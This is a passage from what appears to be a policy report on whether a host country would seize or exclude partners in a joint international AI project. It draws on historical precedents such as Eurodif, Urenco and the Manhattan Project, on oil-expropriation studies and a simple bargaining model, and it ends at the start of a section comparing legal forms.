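The American philanthropist John D. Rockefeller Jr. pledged $2 million for an archaeological museum in Jerusalem, which opened in 1938, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rockefeller Museum*. Emek Shaveh, an Israeli organisation that campaigns on archaeology and heritage, says the founders wanted an international museum under an international council. In 1948, shortly before British rule in Palestine ended, the High Commissioner handed the museum to a board of 12 trustees from scholarly institutions around the world, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Museums in Jerusalem*.

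The trustees' authority came from an outgoing administration, and Jordan, which controlled East Jerusalem after the 1948 war, had signed no treaty with them. Jordan still left them in charge for 18 years. Its director of antiquities had long wanted to take over the museum, and he got his chance when Jerusalem received a new governor. He told one of the trustees, the British archaeologist Kathleen Kenyon, that his reasons were political and nationalistic. In November 1966 Jordan nationalised the museum and took possession of the building and its contents.

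The museum did not earn much, so Jordan gained mostly prestige and control of the collections. The trustees had little bargaining power because they represented universities and academies, which could not freeze Jordan's bank accounts or cut off its supplies.

They never reached a settlement, because Jordan lost the museum within seven months. Israeli troops took it in the war of June 1967, and it has stayed under Israeli control, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Jerusalem's Palestine Archaeological Museum* (2023). *Reconciling National and International Interests* (2017) describes a later ruling in which Israel's Supreme Court allowed officials to move the collections to West Jerusalem. The property had passed to a third state that had made no promises to the trustees, whereas partners who plan for a seizure tend to picture a host that keeps the property and can eventually negotiate.

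### Atomic work with Britain and Canada, 1946

Britain and Canada are the clearest case of exclusion because they lost their place in the American atomic project without losing any facilities. The United States paid for nearly all of the Manhattan Project and owned its main plants. Britain contributed early research and sent scientists to work in American laboratories, including about two dozen at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb. Canada supplied uranium and housed a joint laboratory in Montreal.

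Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set the terms in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Neither country would use the bomb against a third party, or pass information to one, without the other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work. The agreement provided for a full exchange of information between researchers in the same field, but left the large production plants to separate arrangements. It also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain should have after the war. In September 1944 the two leaders initialled a more generous paper at Hyde Park, under which full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, joined Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, in promising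 full and effective cooperation.

These promises were weak because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreements secret and Congress had approved neither. American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park paper. When Congress debated the law that would govern atomic energy in peacetime, most members did not know what Roosevelt had promised. While they were working on the law, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, restricted the sharing of atomic information and made no exception for wartime partners. Anyone who passed on secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

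The two governments disagreed about whether this broke a promise. Attlee believed cooperation had to include the knowledge needed to build a production plant. Truman told him in April 1946 that he would never have signed the November statement if he had thought it committed the United States to that. The wording supports either reading, which is a fault in any agreement meant to restrain a much stronger partner.

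The United States did not share its methods and remained the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. It managed this in under six years partly because its scientists had brought home much of what they had learned.

Britain also had a claim on uranium. The wartime partners had bought ore from the Belgian Congo together, and after the war Britain took half. By late 1947 the Americans wanted more of it, and several senators had been dismayed to learn that Britain could still veto the use of the bomb. In January 1948 Britain agreed to give up the veto and let the United States have the Congo's entire output for two years. It received only limited information in return. Close cooperation on weapons resumed with a treaty in July 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb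 and no longer needed much of what the law had withheld.

Britain gained something from its leverage as a supplier, but it gained far more from building its own bomb. A partner shut out of an AI project could likewise try to build its own system, provided it had the researchers and chips and the technology did not advance too fast for it to catch up.

### Eurodif and Iran, 1979 to 1991

Eurodif, a company dating from 1973, enriched uranium for power stations at a plant in France. France held 28 per cent directly, Italy 25 per cent, and Belgium and Spain 11 per cent each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. The remaining 25 per cent belonged to Sofidif, which was 60 per cent French and 40 per cent Iranian, so Iran indirectly held 10 per cent of Eurodif.

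Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the enrichment plant's output, and that Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. French law alone governed the company, and only France had access to the enrichment technology. Iran's protections were its contracts, which provided for international arbitration, and the French state's guarantee of the loan.

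In 1979 Iran's new revolutionary government dropped the nuclear programme, cancelled its agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying. Eurodif and Sofidif went to court in Paris. According to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, they obtained an order freezing up to nine billion francs that France owed Iran on a loan. Iran argued that state immunity protected its money. France's highest court held in 1984 that this immunity does not cover funds a foreign state has committed to the commercial business that gave rise to the claim. If a partner government lends money to a joint AI project, the host's courts could likewise deny it immunity for those funds.

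The two governments began to settle in 1986, when France agreed to repay $330 million and send the rest of the dispute to arbitration, as MEES's *Financial and Banking News* reported. They were about to sign a final accord in July 1991 when the Iranian foreign minister unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium and the talks stopped, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. At the end of that year, Iran received a settlement that brought France's total repayment to $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this money bought much less than the original loan would have. Iran also kept its indirect stake, but it never received any uranium.

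Each side says the other was unreliable. In the French account, Iran walked away from a valid contract and left French companies with the losses. Iran changed its mind only after the contract had expired in 1990, and by then it was under Western sanctions. In the Iranian account, France held a billion dollars for over a decade and then denied a shareholder the product it had paid for. Arms Control Today notes that Iran has since used the episode to argue for enriching uranium at home.

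France has the better case about the 1979 breach, because Iran chose to cancel before the plant had delivered anything to it. The refusal in 1991 is harder to judge. According to a French text reposted by Akhbarboom, which appears to give the French side's view, the 1991 accords left Iran no right to enriched uranium or to the technology. If so, Iran gave up that right when it signed, though it was negotiating with a government that still owed it money. In a joint AI project, a partner may likewise default after a change of government and want to return ten years later, and a host with sole possession can then decide whether the old bargain still stands.

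Belgium, Italy and Spain were partners in Eurodif under the same host and legal form as Iran, and they had no access to the technology either. Eurodif supplied them, but they had good relations with France and kept to their contracts. Iran's treatment is therefore better evidence of what happens when political relations break down than of how a host normally behaves.

### Two ventures that their hosts left alone

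The physics laboratory CERN has operated since 1954 under a treaty among European states. Switzerland granted it immunities in a 1955 headquarters agreement, and the laboratory's site has extended into France since the 1960s. Neither host has tried to take it over.

A host that seized CERN would gain little and would lose the money and physicists that make its tunnels useful. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so a host can already read whatever the laboratory discovers. Its largest machine runs in a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border, and neither country could operate it without the other's cooperation. The other members also pay most of the budget.

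An AI project modelled on CERN would have this protection only if it published as CERN does. Most of the larger proposals would keep their most capable models secret, for good safety reasons, and a secret model is worth more to a host than a published result. CERN's long peace with its hosts is therefore weak evidence of how a host would treat a project like MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI.

Urenco is a closer comparison, because it owns something that a government might want to keep for itself. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, which can also produce material for weapons. The treaty requires the three governments to agree unanimously on important matters. Urenco is a commercial company without CERN's immunities, so immunity cannot explain why its hosts have left it alone.

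Arms Control Today contrasts Urenco, which is based on a treaty, with Eurodif, where only the host had access to the technology and the other partners struggled to make informed decisions. In Urenco, all three countries took part in the technical work. Britain and the Netherlands had plants from the start, and West Germany opened one at Gronau in 1985. A government that seized the plant on its own soil would then have risked its stake in the other two. It would also have gained little it could not already use. Britain had nuclear weapons before Urenco existed, and the Netherlands and West Germany had promised not to acquire them.

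These arrangements did not prevent all trouble. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament objected to a contract to supply Brazil without stricter safeguards, and Urenco's other partners had to deal with the consequences. In the same decade Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. The partners had guarded against each other, and Urenco's plants stayed in place, but this did not stop a subcontractor's employee from taking the technology.

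Both Urenco and the East African Community had property in every member state, but only Urenco held together. Two differences probably matter most. Urenco's partners could each run a working plant and use the shared technology, while Uganda had only 13 per cent of the community's assets and depended on Kenya's railway to reach the sea. Urenco's governments were also allies in NATO and partners in the European Community for most of its history, so they had much to lose from a quarrel. No one can say how much of Urenco's success comes from its design and how much from that friendship, because the three governments have never had a dispute severe enough to test the design.

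### Comparing the cases

| Venture | Protection on paper | What the host did | What partners could still use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez Canal Company | 99-year concession under Egyptian law | Seizure | Reserves abroad, frozen Egyptian assets | Partial compensation, agreed after 21 months |
| East African Community | Treaty that had stopped working | Each state kept what it held | Property on their own soil | Division agreed after 7 years |
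| Jerusalem museum | International board without a treaty | Seizure | Very little | No settlement |
| Atomic project | Secret agreements between leaders | Exclusion | Uranium, returning scientists | Limited exchange in 1948, close cooperation in 1958 |
| Eurodif | Contracts under French law | Froze repayments after Iran cancelled, later refused uranium | Arbitration, a 10 per cent indirect stake | Money repaid by 1991, no uranium |
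| CERN | Treaty and immunities | Left it alone | Budget, staff, published results | Still shared |
| Urenco | Treaty requiring unanimity | Left it alone | Plants and technology at home | Still shared |

Partners that recovered something usually held an asset that the host wanted and could not reach. Written promises alone were less effective. The concession, the Quebec Agreement and the East African treaty all failed when the host's political interests changed, although they later gave negotiators a starting point for calculating what the host owed.

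Seven cases are too few to support any estimate of how often hosts break their commitments. Historians and journalists wrote about these cases mostly because something went wrong, and historians have overlooked many joint ventures that have run uneventfully for decades. Statistical studies of expropriation cover far more cases and give a better idea of frequency. The five hosts that took something also faced different choices. Iran had already cancelled its contract, and the East African states were dividing a community that none of them still wanted to run.

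The greatest limitation of this record is that none of these hosts took anything they could copy in a few hours and use the same day, as they could with model weights. Atomic knowledge comes closest, but Britain still needed reactors, a plutonium plant and almost six years to turn what its scientists remembered into a bomb.

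## Working out when a host would gain by seizing the project

Jordan left the museum's trustees in charge for 18 years before it took the building, so partners cannot assume that a host's tolerance will last. Economists have studied why governments turn against foreign owners, looking mostly at the oil industry. Their findings suggest a rough way to judge whether a host would gain by seizing a joint AI project and which protections would change that.

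### The obsolescing bargain

An investor is in its strongest position before it has spent anything. Governments that want its money have to offer good terms, because it can still build somewhere else. Once the investor has paid for a mine or a refinery, it cannot move the site to another country. The government can then raise taxes or rewrite the contract, knowing that the investor will put up with a great deal before it leaves. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). His model is called the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date once the money is sunk. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages, and calls Vernon's model the best-known account of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

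Data centres fit this pattern well. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note to investors, points out that a software business can move its staff or workloads, while a campus tied to one grid connection, water system and set of permits generally cannot move. Governments now compete for these campuses with tax breaks and quick permits, but many also face voters who object to the strain on electricity and water. A host that later wants to put pressure on a project may therefore have a reason that voters support. The note advertises the firm's services, so the firm has reason to stress the danger, but its point that these campuses are hard to move is undisputed.

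Suppose nine governments are choosing which of three countries will host a €10 billion data centre. They can ask each candidate for guaranteed power and arbitration abroad, and go to the next one if it refuses. Two years later, when they have spent €8 billion, the host asks for priority use of a tenth of the chips. They agree, because starting again elsewhere would cost far more. The governments should therefore have every promise they need in force before they make the first large payment.

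The original bargain goes out of date faster in some industries than in others. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained how governments treated them, but power did not inherently shift towards the host over time, as it does in mining and oil. This is probably because a factory keeps needing new designs and parts from its parent company, while an oil well keeps producing after the driller leaves. A joint AI project resembles both. Its buildings and grid connection would remain useful without the foreign partners, but its chips would fall behind within a few years, and most hosts would have to bargain with foreign suppliers for newer ones.

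### When governments expropriate

Expropriation is rare. Even at its peak, between 1960 and 1976, governments in developing countries seized fewer than 5 per cent of foreign-owned firms, according to Stephen Kobrin's research, cited in *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022). That average offers little reassurance to the partners in an AI project, because the timing of seizures was not random.

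Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006. Their earlier VoxEU article, *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, summarised a version covering 73 nationalisations up to 2002. For each year they compared the oil price with its long-term trend, and they rated each country's institutions by how democratic it was and how far other bodies could restrain its leaders. They also compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could not explain the result.

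Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil was expensive and when institutions were weak. The same country was more likely to do it when its institutions had weakened. Most of the nationalisations happened in the 1970s, when prices were very high. They almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and began again when prices recovered.

A government could take most of the windfall from a high price and still leave the more efficient foreign company in charge, by writing a contract under which its tax rate rises with the price. But according to VoxEU, such a contract needs an enforcer, and the government is both the enforcer and one of the parties. Only its interest in future production and the checks on its power at home hold it to the deal. When the price is high enough, the immediate gain outweighs the future income, and the government may seize the company even though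 output will fall. A host state that signs a treaty with its AI partners is likewise both enforcer and party on its own soil.

Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, used the tax terms of 2,468 oil contracts in 38 countries to study how companies and governments share the risk of price changes. They too found that expropriation was more likely when prices were high. It was also more likely when the country had local expertise in producing oil and gas, and when the government would lose little by breaking its word. In their model, a company cannot directly observe how much the government would lose, so even the best contract it can write leaves some chance of expropriation. The finding on expertise is the most useful for AI, because a host with its own capable engineers needs its partners less.

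The penalty for breaking a promise also depends on what other governments have done. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, looked at 65 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005 and found that nationalisations came in waves. He argues that the first governments to act made retaliation against later ones less likely. He also thinks governments are more likely to nationalise when they see the division of profits as unfair. Iran nationalised in 1951, when oil was cheap, after years of Britain keeping more of the profit than Iran did. Saudi Arabia, which shared profits almost equally with the United States, waited until the 1970s. Two countries are not much evidence, and Mahdavi reports weaker support for this explanation than for the others.

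The evidence that partners can reduce the risk of seizure by choosing a democratic host is mixed. Esberg and Perlman (2023), in *Covert Confiscation*, examined expropriations in developing countries between 1960 and 2014. Governments under stronger political constraints were less likely to expropriate openly, but they were nearly as likely to do it covertly, through forced sales or renegotiated contracts. These methods are easier to justify and often face lower hurdles in parliament. Their 2021 draft also cites research finding that democracies are more likely than other governments to expropriate in industries that employ few people, and a data centre employs very few people for its cost.

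The draft leaves out ordinary regulation that harms investors, so its figures would miss most of what a host could do to an AI project by exclusion or coercion. These studies also concern companies, and mostly poorer countries, whereas an AI project's partners would be governments. Governments have more power to retaliate, but the studies do not measure how much that would help.

### A simple test

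The oil studies point to the same few quantities again and again, and a designer can put them into one inequality:

- V is the value of everything the project will produce.
- s is the share of that value the host receives if it cooperates.
- p is the chance that the seized assets work without the partners.
- C is the cost that the partners can impose on the host in return.

A host that cooperates receives sV. A host that seizes the project has a chance p of keeping all of V, which is worth pV on average, and it pays C either way. Seizure therefore pays if pV − C is greater than sV, which rearranges to:

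**(p − s)V > C**

Suppose the host's share is half (s = 0.5) and the partners can impose a cost of 100, in billions of euros or any other unit. If the seized assets would probably work (p = 0.9), the host gains by seizing once V exceeds 250, which is 100 / (0.9 − 0.5). If they might well fail (p = 0.6), V has to exceed 1,000. If p is no higher than the host's share, the host never gains by seizing, because it would give up a certain half for at best an even chance of the whole, and would also bear the cost the partners impose.

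| Chance that seized assets work (p) | Seizure pays above this V if C = 100 | Seizure pays above this V if C = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 or less | Never | Never |

Doubling the penalty doubles the project value above which the host gains from seizure, so a project whose value grows tenfold needs a penalty ten times as large to stay equally safe. At V = 2,500 and p = 0.9, the partners would have to threaten a penalty of 1,000, and a penalty of 100 written into the treaty when the project was small would do little to deter the host. Lowering p still works as the project grows because it reduces the host's gain on every unit of value. The main way to lower p is to divide the compute and the model weights among several countries.

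Some penalties grow with the value of the project, including several of the threats that Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using to bring the United States into such a project. Partners could close their markets to the host's AI products, supply chips to its rival or build a competing system. Losing a foreign market costs the host more as its products become more valuable. If a penalty is always a fixed fraction of V, then V drops out of the inequality, and the partners only have to make that fraction larger than p − s. But such a penalty works only if the host still needs those markets when it decides whether to seize the project.

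The partners could also offer the host a larger share. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity. If s is 0.52, p is 0.9 and C is 100, seizure pays once V exceeds about 263, which is hardly better than before. A share of 0.7 would raise the threshold to 500, but the other eight founders would then be paying for a project that mostly belonged to the United States.

A host can profit from a credible threat without carrying it out. At V = 500, with p at 0.9 and C at 100, seizure is worth 350 to the host and cooperation only 250. The host can demand a 70 per cent share, which is also worth 350, and the partners are better off accepting than losing everything. So the inequality also shows roughly when partners should expect a demand for new terms. Oil companies are familiar with such demands. In 2006, Shell halved its stake in Russia's Sakhalin field at a price that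 was widely thought far too low, according to Stroebel and van Benthem.

The same condition applies to exclusion, usually with a smaller C. An order that locks out foreign researchers for security reasons is harder to condemn than a seizure by soldiers, and the partners may disagree about whether to punish it. If C falls from 100 to 20 while p stays at 0.9, the host gains once V exceeds 50. A penalty that deters open seizure for years may therefore not deter exclusion at all.

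### Why a host might seize sooner

The test assumes that the host wants only the project's output. Governments also care about their position relative to others, as Bostrom notes, and a host might value sole control of an advanced model at well above V because it would be free of the partners' limits on military use and its rivals would not have the model. If sole control is worth twice as much to the host as the shared output, the host gains by seizing the project when 2pV − C is greater than sV. At a p of 0.5, the host could not gain under the original test, but it now gains once V exceeds 200. To prevent a gain at any V, the partners would have to reduce p to 0.25.

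Sole control could also be worth less than V. Past oil expropriations reduced output and national income, according to VoxEU, and a host that took over an AI laboratory would have to handle any dangerous model alone. A cautious government would count both against seizure, but a designer should not rely on such caution, because the governments that worry least about running a project are the most likely to seize it.

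Leaders may also get p wrong. If V is 500 and the true p is 0.6, seizure would leave the host 50 worse off than cooperation. But a minister who believes that p is 0.9 expects to gain 100 and goes ahead, and the partners lose their half, worth 250. Partners can also overrate their importance, as the Suez Canal Company did with its pilots. A protection that the host has not heard of, or does not believe in, will not deter it. The partners therefore have a reason to show the host's engineers why a seized site would fail, even though some security staff would rather keep the details secret.

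In a project with data centres in several countries, a host that would otherwise cooperate may seize the project because it fears that another host will do so first. If V is 200, s is 0.5, p is 0.9 and C is 100, seizure is worth 80 and cooperation 100, so the host should stay in. But if it sees a 30 per cent chance that another country will take the project and leave it with nothing, cooperation is worth only 70. Seizure becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 20 per cent. Each host's preparations would also alarm the others, so a false rumour could set off a seizure that no government had wanted.

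The oil studies cannot show how likely a government is to seize a project for fear that another will seize it first, because one country can rarely take another's oil field before its owner does. The waves of oil nationalization that Mahdavi describes look similar, but he attributes them to a falling risk of retaliation. A government may follow others because it feels safe, even if it does not fear them. If he is right, the first seizure of an AI project anywhere would still make later ones more likely, especially if the partners do not punish it.

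Reputation is the other weak point. A government that seizes an oil company loses future investment, which makes up much of C. In a model by Paltseva and colleagues, the company never invests again after the government breaks a promise. The government therefore keeps its word only if the future relationship is worth at least as much to it as the profit it could take today, after allowing for the chance that the courts would stop it. A host that expects a lasting lead from AI may see little value in any future relationship. C would then shrink to the losses the partners could impose immediately.

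Bostrom proposes a protection that depends less on foreign opinion. If wealthy and influential people in many countries, including the host, own shares in the company, they have a personal reason to defend its property rights. This raises C through the host's domestic politics. But the host could compensate its own citizens and take only the foreigners' shares. Bostrom also warns that any form of governance will come under great strain as the world approaches an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves extremely fast. Even so, a host with large debts, foreign bases and export industries would be staking all of them on a prediction that it would gain a lasting lead.

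### Sudden and gradual progress

Oil prices rise and fall, so a government tempted to seize an oil project during a boom may soon have less reason to do it. The value of AI could keep rising, and the temptation to seize an AI project could grow with it. The faster the value rises, the less time the partners have to respond.

Suppose V is 50 today, s is 0.5, p is 0.9 and C is 100, so the host would gain by seizing the project once V exceeds 250. V would reach that level in almost nine years if it grows by 20 per cent a year, and in a little over two if it doubles every year. If a new training method makes the project ten times as valuable within a month, V would pass 250 before most boards would next meet and before any group of governments could renegotiate a treaty.

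A sudden jump can also raise p, because the host needs the partners' researchers less once the model can do most of their work. Suppose V is 200, p is 0.6, s is 0.5 and the penalty C is 100. The host's gain from seizure before the penalty, (p − s)V, is then 20. Doubling V alone would raise it to 40, and raising p alone to 0.9 would raise it to 80. Both changes together would raise it to 160, which exceeds the penalty, so an advance that makes the model more valuable and the staff less necessary can make seizure worthwhile even when neither change would do so alone.

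Gradual progress gives the partners time to add protections and spread their spending. Until the late 1960s, the largest oil companies could count on the threat of American or British military force to protect their contracts. Paltseva and colleagues found that when that protection faded, the companies began to delay investment, production and tax payments in countries with weak institutions, by about five years at first. The delay meant the host always had more to gain by waiting than by seizing. AI partners could likewise hold back the next shipment of chips or round of funding until the host had kept its promises for a while. This works as long as the next stage is worth more to the host than what it already holds, which may not be true after a sudden jump.

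But slow progress carries the risk that Vernon described. Each year the host's own engineers learn more about the site, and p gradually rises. A partner that checks the figures only at signing may not notice that p has gone from 0.6 to 0.8. At C = 100, that increase lowers the danger point from 1,000 to about 333 without any technical breakthrough.

Leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter as much as the pace itself. Forethought compares two situations in Washington. In one, political leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet. In the other, they take seriously the possibility that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year and that the economy could start doubling annually. In the second case, the United States would accept much larger sacrifices, and other countries would respond more drastically. Forethought mentions cyber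 attacks, strikes on data centres and even war. It discusses these as reasons for the United States to join a project, but they apply equally to a host thinking of seizing one. Belief in an explosion therefore raises both V and C. V would probably rise faster, because the host could revise its estimate of V overnight, while its partners would still have to agree on an attack and convince the host that they meant it.

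Forethought considers the first situation more likely, though it thinks countries are more likely to create a joint project in the second. It suggests making political leaders more aware that an explosion might be near, but that awareness would also make the project more tempting for its host to seize. Governments may therefore create a joint project just when they have most reason to fear a seizure and little time to build protections. It makes sense to design for the fast case even if the slow one is more likely, because a design that keeps p low after a sudden jump will also work over ten quiet years, while a fixed penalty suited to those years could fail within a month.

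## Choosing the host country and the legal form

Much of the test for whether a host would gain from seizure depends on which country is chosen. The host's own engineers and power supply largely determine whether the seized assets would work, and the penalty depends on how much the host needs its partners' trade. The test does not account for pressure from a third state, which may force a host to break commitments it wants to keep.

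| Host | Capacity | Temptation to seize | Resistance to outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | Highest, since it already has power, chips and engineers | High, because it could carry on alone | High |
| Small neutral state | Limited by land and electricity | Low only if it can neither run nor sell the model | Low |
| Several members | High in total, with some loss of efficiency | Lower for each, if no single site is enough | Moderate, because an outsider must press several governments |
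| Zone under international administration | That of the surrounding country | That of the surrounding country, though a seizure would be a plainer breach | That of the surrounding country |

The MAGIC proposal named Singapore as a possible neutral host. Singapore uses about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre would add roughly 15 per cent to national demand. The government largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, partly because of the power they use.

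A small host can have more reason to seize a project than a majority owner, because it has less to lose by ending the partnership. Suppose the small host receives 5 per cent of the project's value, has an even chance of running the seized assets, and faces a penalty of 100. It would gain from seizure once the project is worth more than about 222, whereas the threshold for a majority owner with a 90 per cent chance of success is about 263. If the partners paid the small host enough rent to raise its share to 20 per cent, its threshold would rise to 333. A host with no capable engineers could still sell the model weights to a richer state, so the partners should base their estimate of the chance of success on the most capable likely buyer.

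Neutral states also give way to stronger ones. In 2009 Switzerland agreed to give the American tax authorities details of about 4,450 accounts at the bank UBS, despite its bank secrecy laws. A Swiss court ruled against the transfers in January 2010, but parliament approved the agreement that June so that they could go ahead. A joint AI project in Switzerland might therefore lose its protection because of a demand from the United States, even if Switzerland itself posed little threat.

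With several hosts, an outsider has to persuade or threaten more governments. The partners can also retaliate. Bostrom notes that a government could seize the data centres on its own soil if the main host broke the agreement. That threat deters the main host only if those data centres are useful without the rest of the project.

### Germany's plan for an internationally run zone

A host could also give up part of its authority over the site. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, proposed this for uranium enrichment in September 2006, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Proposes Shared Nuclear Facilities* (2006). Western governments feared that Iran would use its own enrichment plant to make material for bombs. Steinmeier wanted countries like Iran to buy fuel from a shared plant under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. A third country would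 provide the land, and the states that paid for the plant would have a right to its fuel, according to Dawn's *Enrichment under UN monitoring proposed*. By May 2007 Steinmeier was calling the site "virtually extra-territorial" and comparing it to the UN headquarters in New York, in remarks quoted in DW's *Neutral Nuclear Facility* (2007).

Germany's *Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project (MESP)* (2008) describes a commercial plant, owned by interested states or their industries, on territory that the IAEA would administer. The host would transfer enough legal authority to the agency to protect the plant from interference. Germany followed this in July 2009 with two draft agreements, one for the owners and one for the host. Both appear in French in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 9 juillet 2009 reçue de la mission permanente* (2009).

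Under the drafts, no state could own a majority of the company. Host officials could enter the zone only with the consent of the agency's director general. The host's laws would still apply there, but the agency could override them by regulation, and its regulation would stand during any dispute over a conflict. The agency alone would control imports and exports. A similar clause would protect an AI laboratory from the kind of order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026, as long as the host respected the clause.

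The plan also made the plant less useful to anyone who seized it. An outside supplier would install and maintain the enrichment machines, and neither the host nor the owners would learn how they worked. The IAEA also describes a condition that the host country have no enrichment capability. A government that took the plant could run the machines for a while but would struggle to repair or copy them. Sealed equipment would protect an AI project less well, because a host can run a finished model without knowing how its developers trained it.

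Whatever its legal status, the zone would have relied on the host's police to guard its boundary and on the host's utilities for electricity. The host promised to treat the zone's needs as at least as important as those of its own essential government bodies. That clause would be useful for a data centre too, but the host could still have cut off the zone's power.

No host or group of owners ever signed the agreements. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, identified the main obstacles while Germany was still working on the drafts. He expected plants already operating, under construction or planned to cover at least 75 per cent of demand for the next two decades. About 80 per cent of the world's nuclear power came from countries that had their own enrichment plants or belonged to a consortium, and most countries were satisfied with the market. The firms and governments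 that held the technology had little reason to give up control of it. Germany was also competing with other schemes for attention. Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, counted 12 proposals from the preceding few years. Iran, meanwhile, wanted to enrich uranium at home.

Lack of demand would probably be a smaller obstacle for AI than for uranium enrichment, because governments that fear losing access to the best models have no well-supplied market to fall back on, as uranium buyers do. The reluctance of technology holders would be a greater obstacle, because the leading AI developers are worth far more than any enrichment company and their home governments increasingly treat their models as security assets.

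The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is the closest thing to Germany's zone that anyone has built. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million for it in 2006, and governments later gave about $100 million more. Glaser considered the scheme robust because it was well funded and the IAEA would own and oversee the bank. Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in August 2015, the storage building opened in 2017, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The agency owns up to 90 tonnes there, enough to fuel one large reactor.

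The International Atomic Energy Agency's low-enriched uranium bank is a warehouse on the grounds of a Kazakh metallurgical plant, and it contains no enrichment machines. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and could not use the stock in weapons without enriching it much further, so it would gain almost nothing by seizing it. The bank is good evidence that a state will accept international property on its soil, but weak evidence that it would not seize an advanced AI model. Even this small store needed transit agreements with Russia and China, because Kazakhstan has no route to the open sea.

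*The Camp Zeist Solution to the Iranian Nuclear Problem* (Opinio Juris, 2025) revives the idea of a zone, proposing an Iranian enrichment plant on another state's soil, perhaps China's. It models the arrangement on the Scottish court that sat in the Netherlands to try the Lockerbie bombing suspects, and argues that the host would lose no more territory than it does to an embassy. That may be true in law, but the Scottish court sat for less than two years and had nothing the Dutch wanted to keep.

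### The United States as majority owner and main host

Forethought takes the opposite approach to Germany's. Its "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and half the data centres. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that follow the project's rules would receive 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but any companies that invested would have no vote.

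Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include the choice of developer, the values a model must follow, its deployment and any release of its weights. The United States could block any major decision, but it would need its partners' support to pass one. Staff vetting is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could probably pass clearance rules that excluded its partners' nationals.

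The requirement for six founders to agree appears in Forethought's summary of the plan but not in its draft treaty, and leaving it out could remove the partners' main protection. Companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds it would need to take major decisions alone. If only the founders voted, as they might at the start, it would have 52 of 67, or about 78 per cent. Any partner should insist that the treaty itself require the founders' agreement.

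Forethought proposes these terms because it considers them feasible. The United States leads in AI and would probably dominate under any realistic alternative, so it would not give up a majority. By joining, it would get help with costs, access to foreign researchers and a first claim on new chips.

The obvious objection is that a majority owner that is also the main host needs its partners least. The United States already has the engineers and the power supply, and the companies most likely to win the development contract are American. The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The partners might therefore have to renegotiate after the United States had got most of what it wanted from them. The original Intelsat also began under American dominance, and other countries gained power later. But a satellite network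 needs customers and ground stations abroad, while a country with AGI might be able to do without foreign partners.

Forethought answers that partners should compare the plan with an American project in which they would have no votes or shares. It wants the other founders to form a coalition first and bargain together, which should get them better terms than eight separate negotiations. It also proposes shared kill switches and divided model weights, because it accepts that the United States might defect.

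This is a good argument for joining, but the host could still seize the project. If the technical protections failed, the partners would have helped pay for an American project. A government that accepts the 52 per cent plan should therefore pay in stages and keep a capable research group at home. Britain in effect had such a group once its scientists came back from the Manhattan Project.

### Comparing the legal forms

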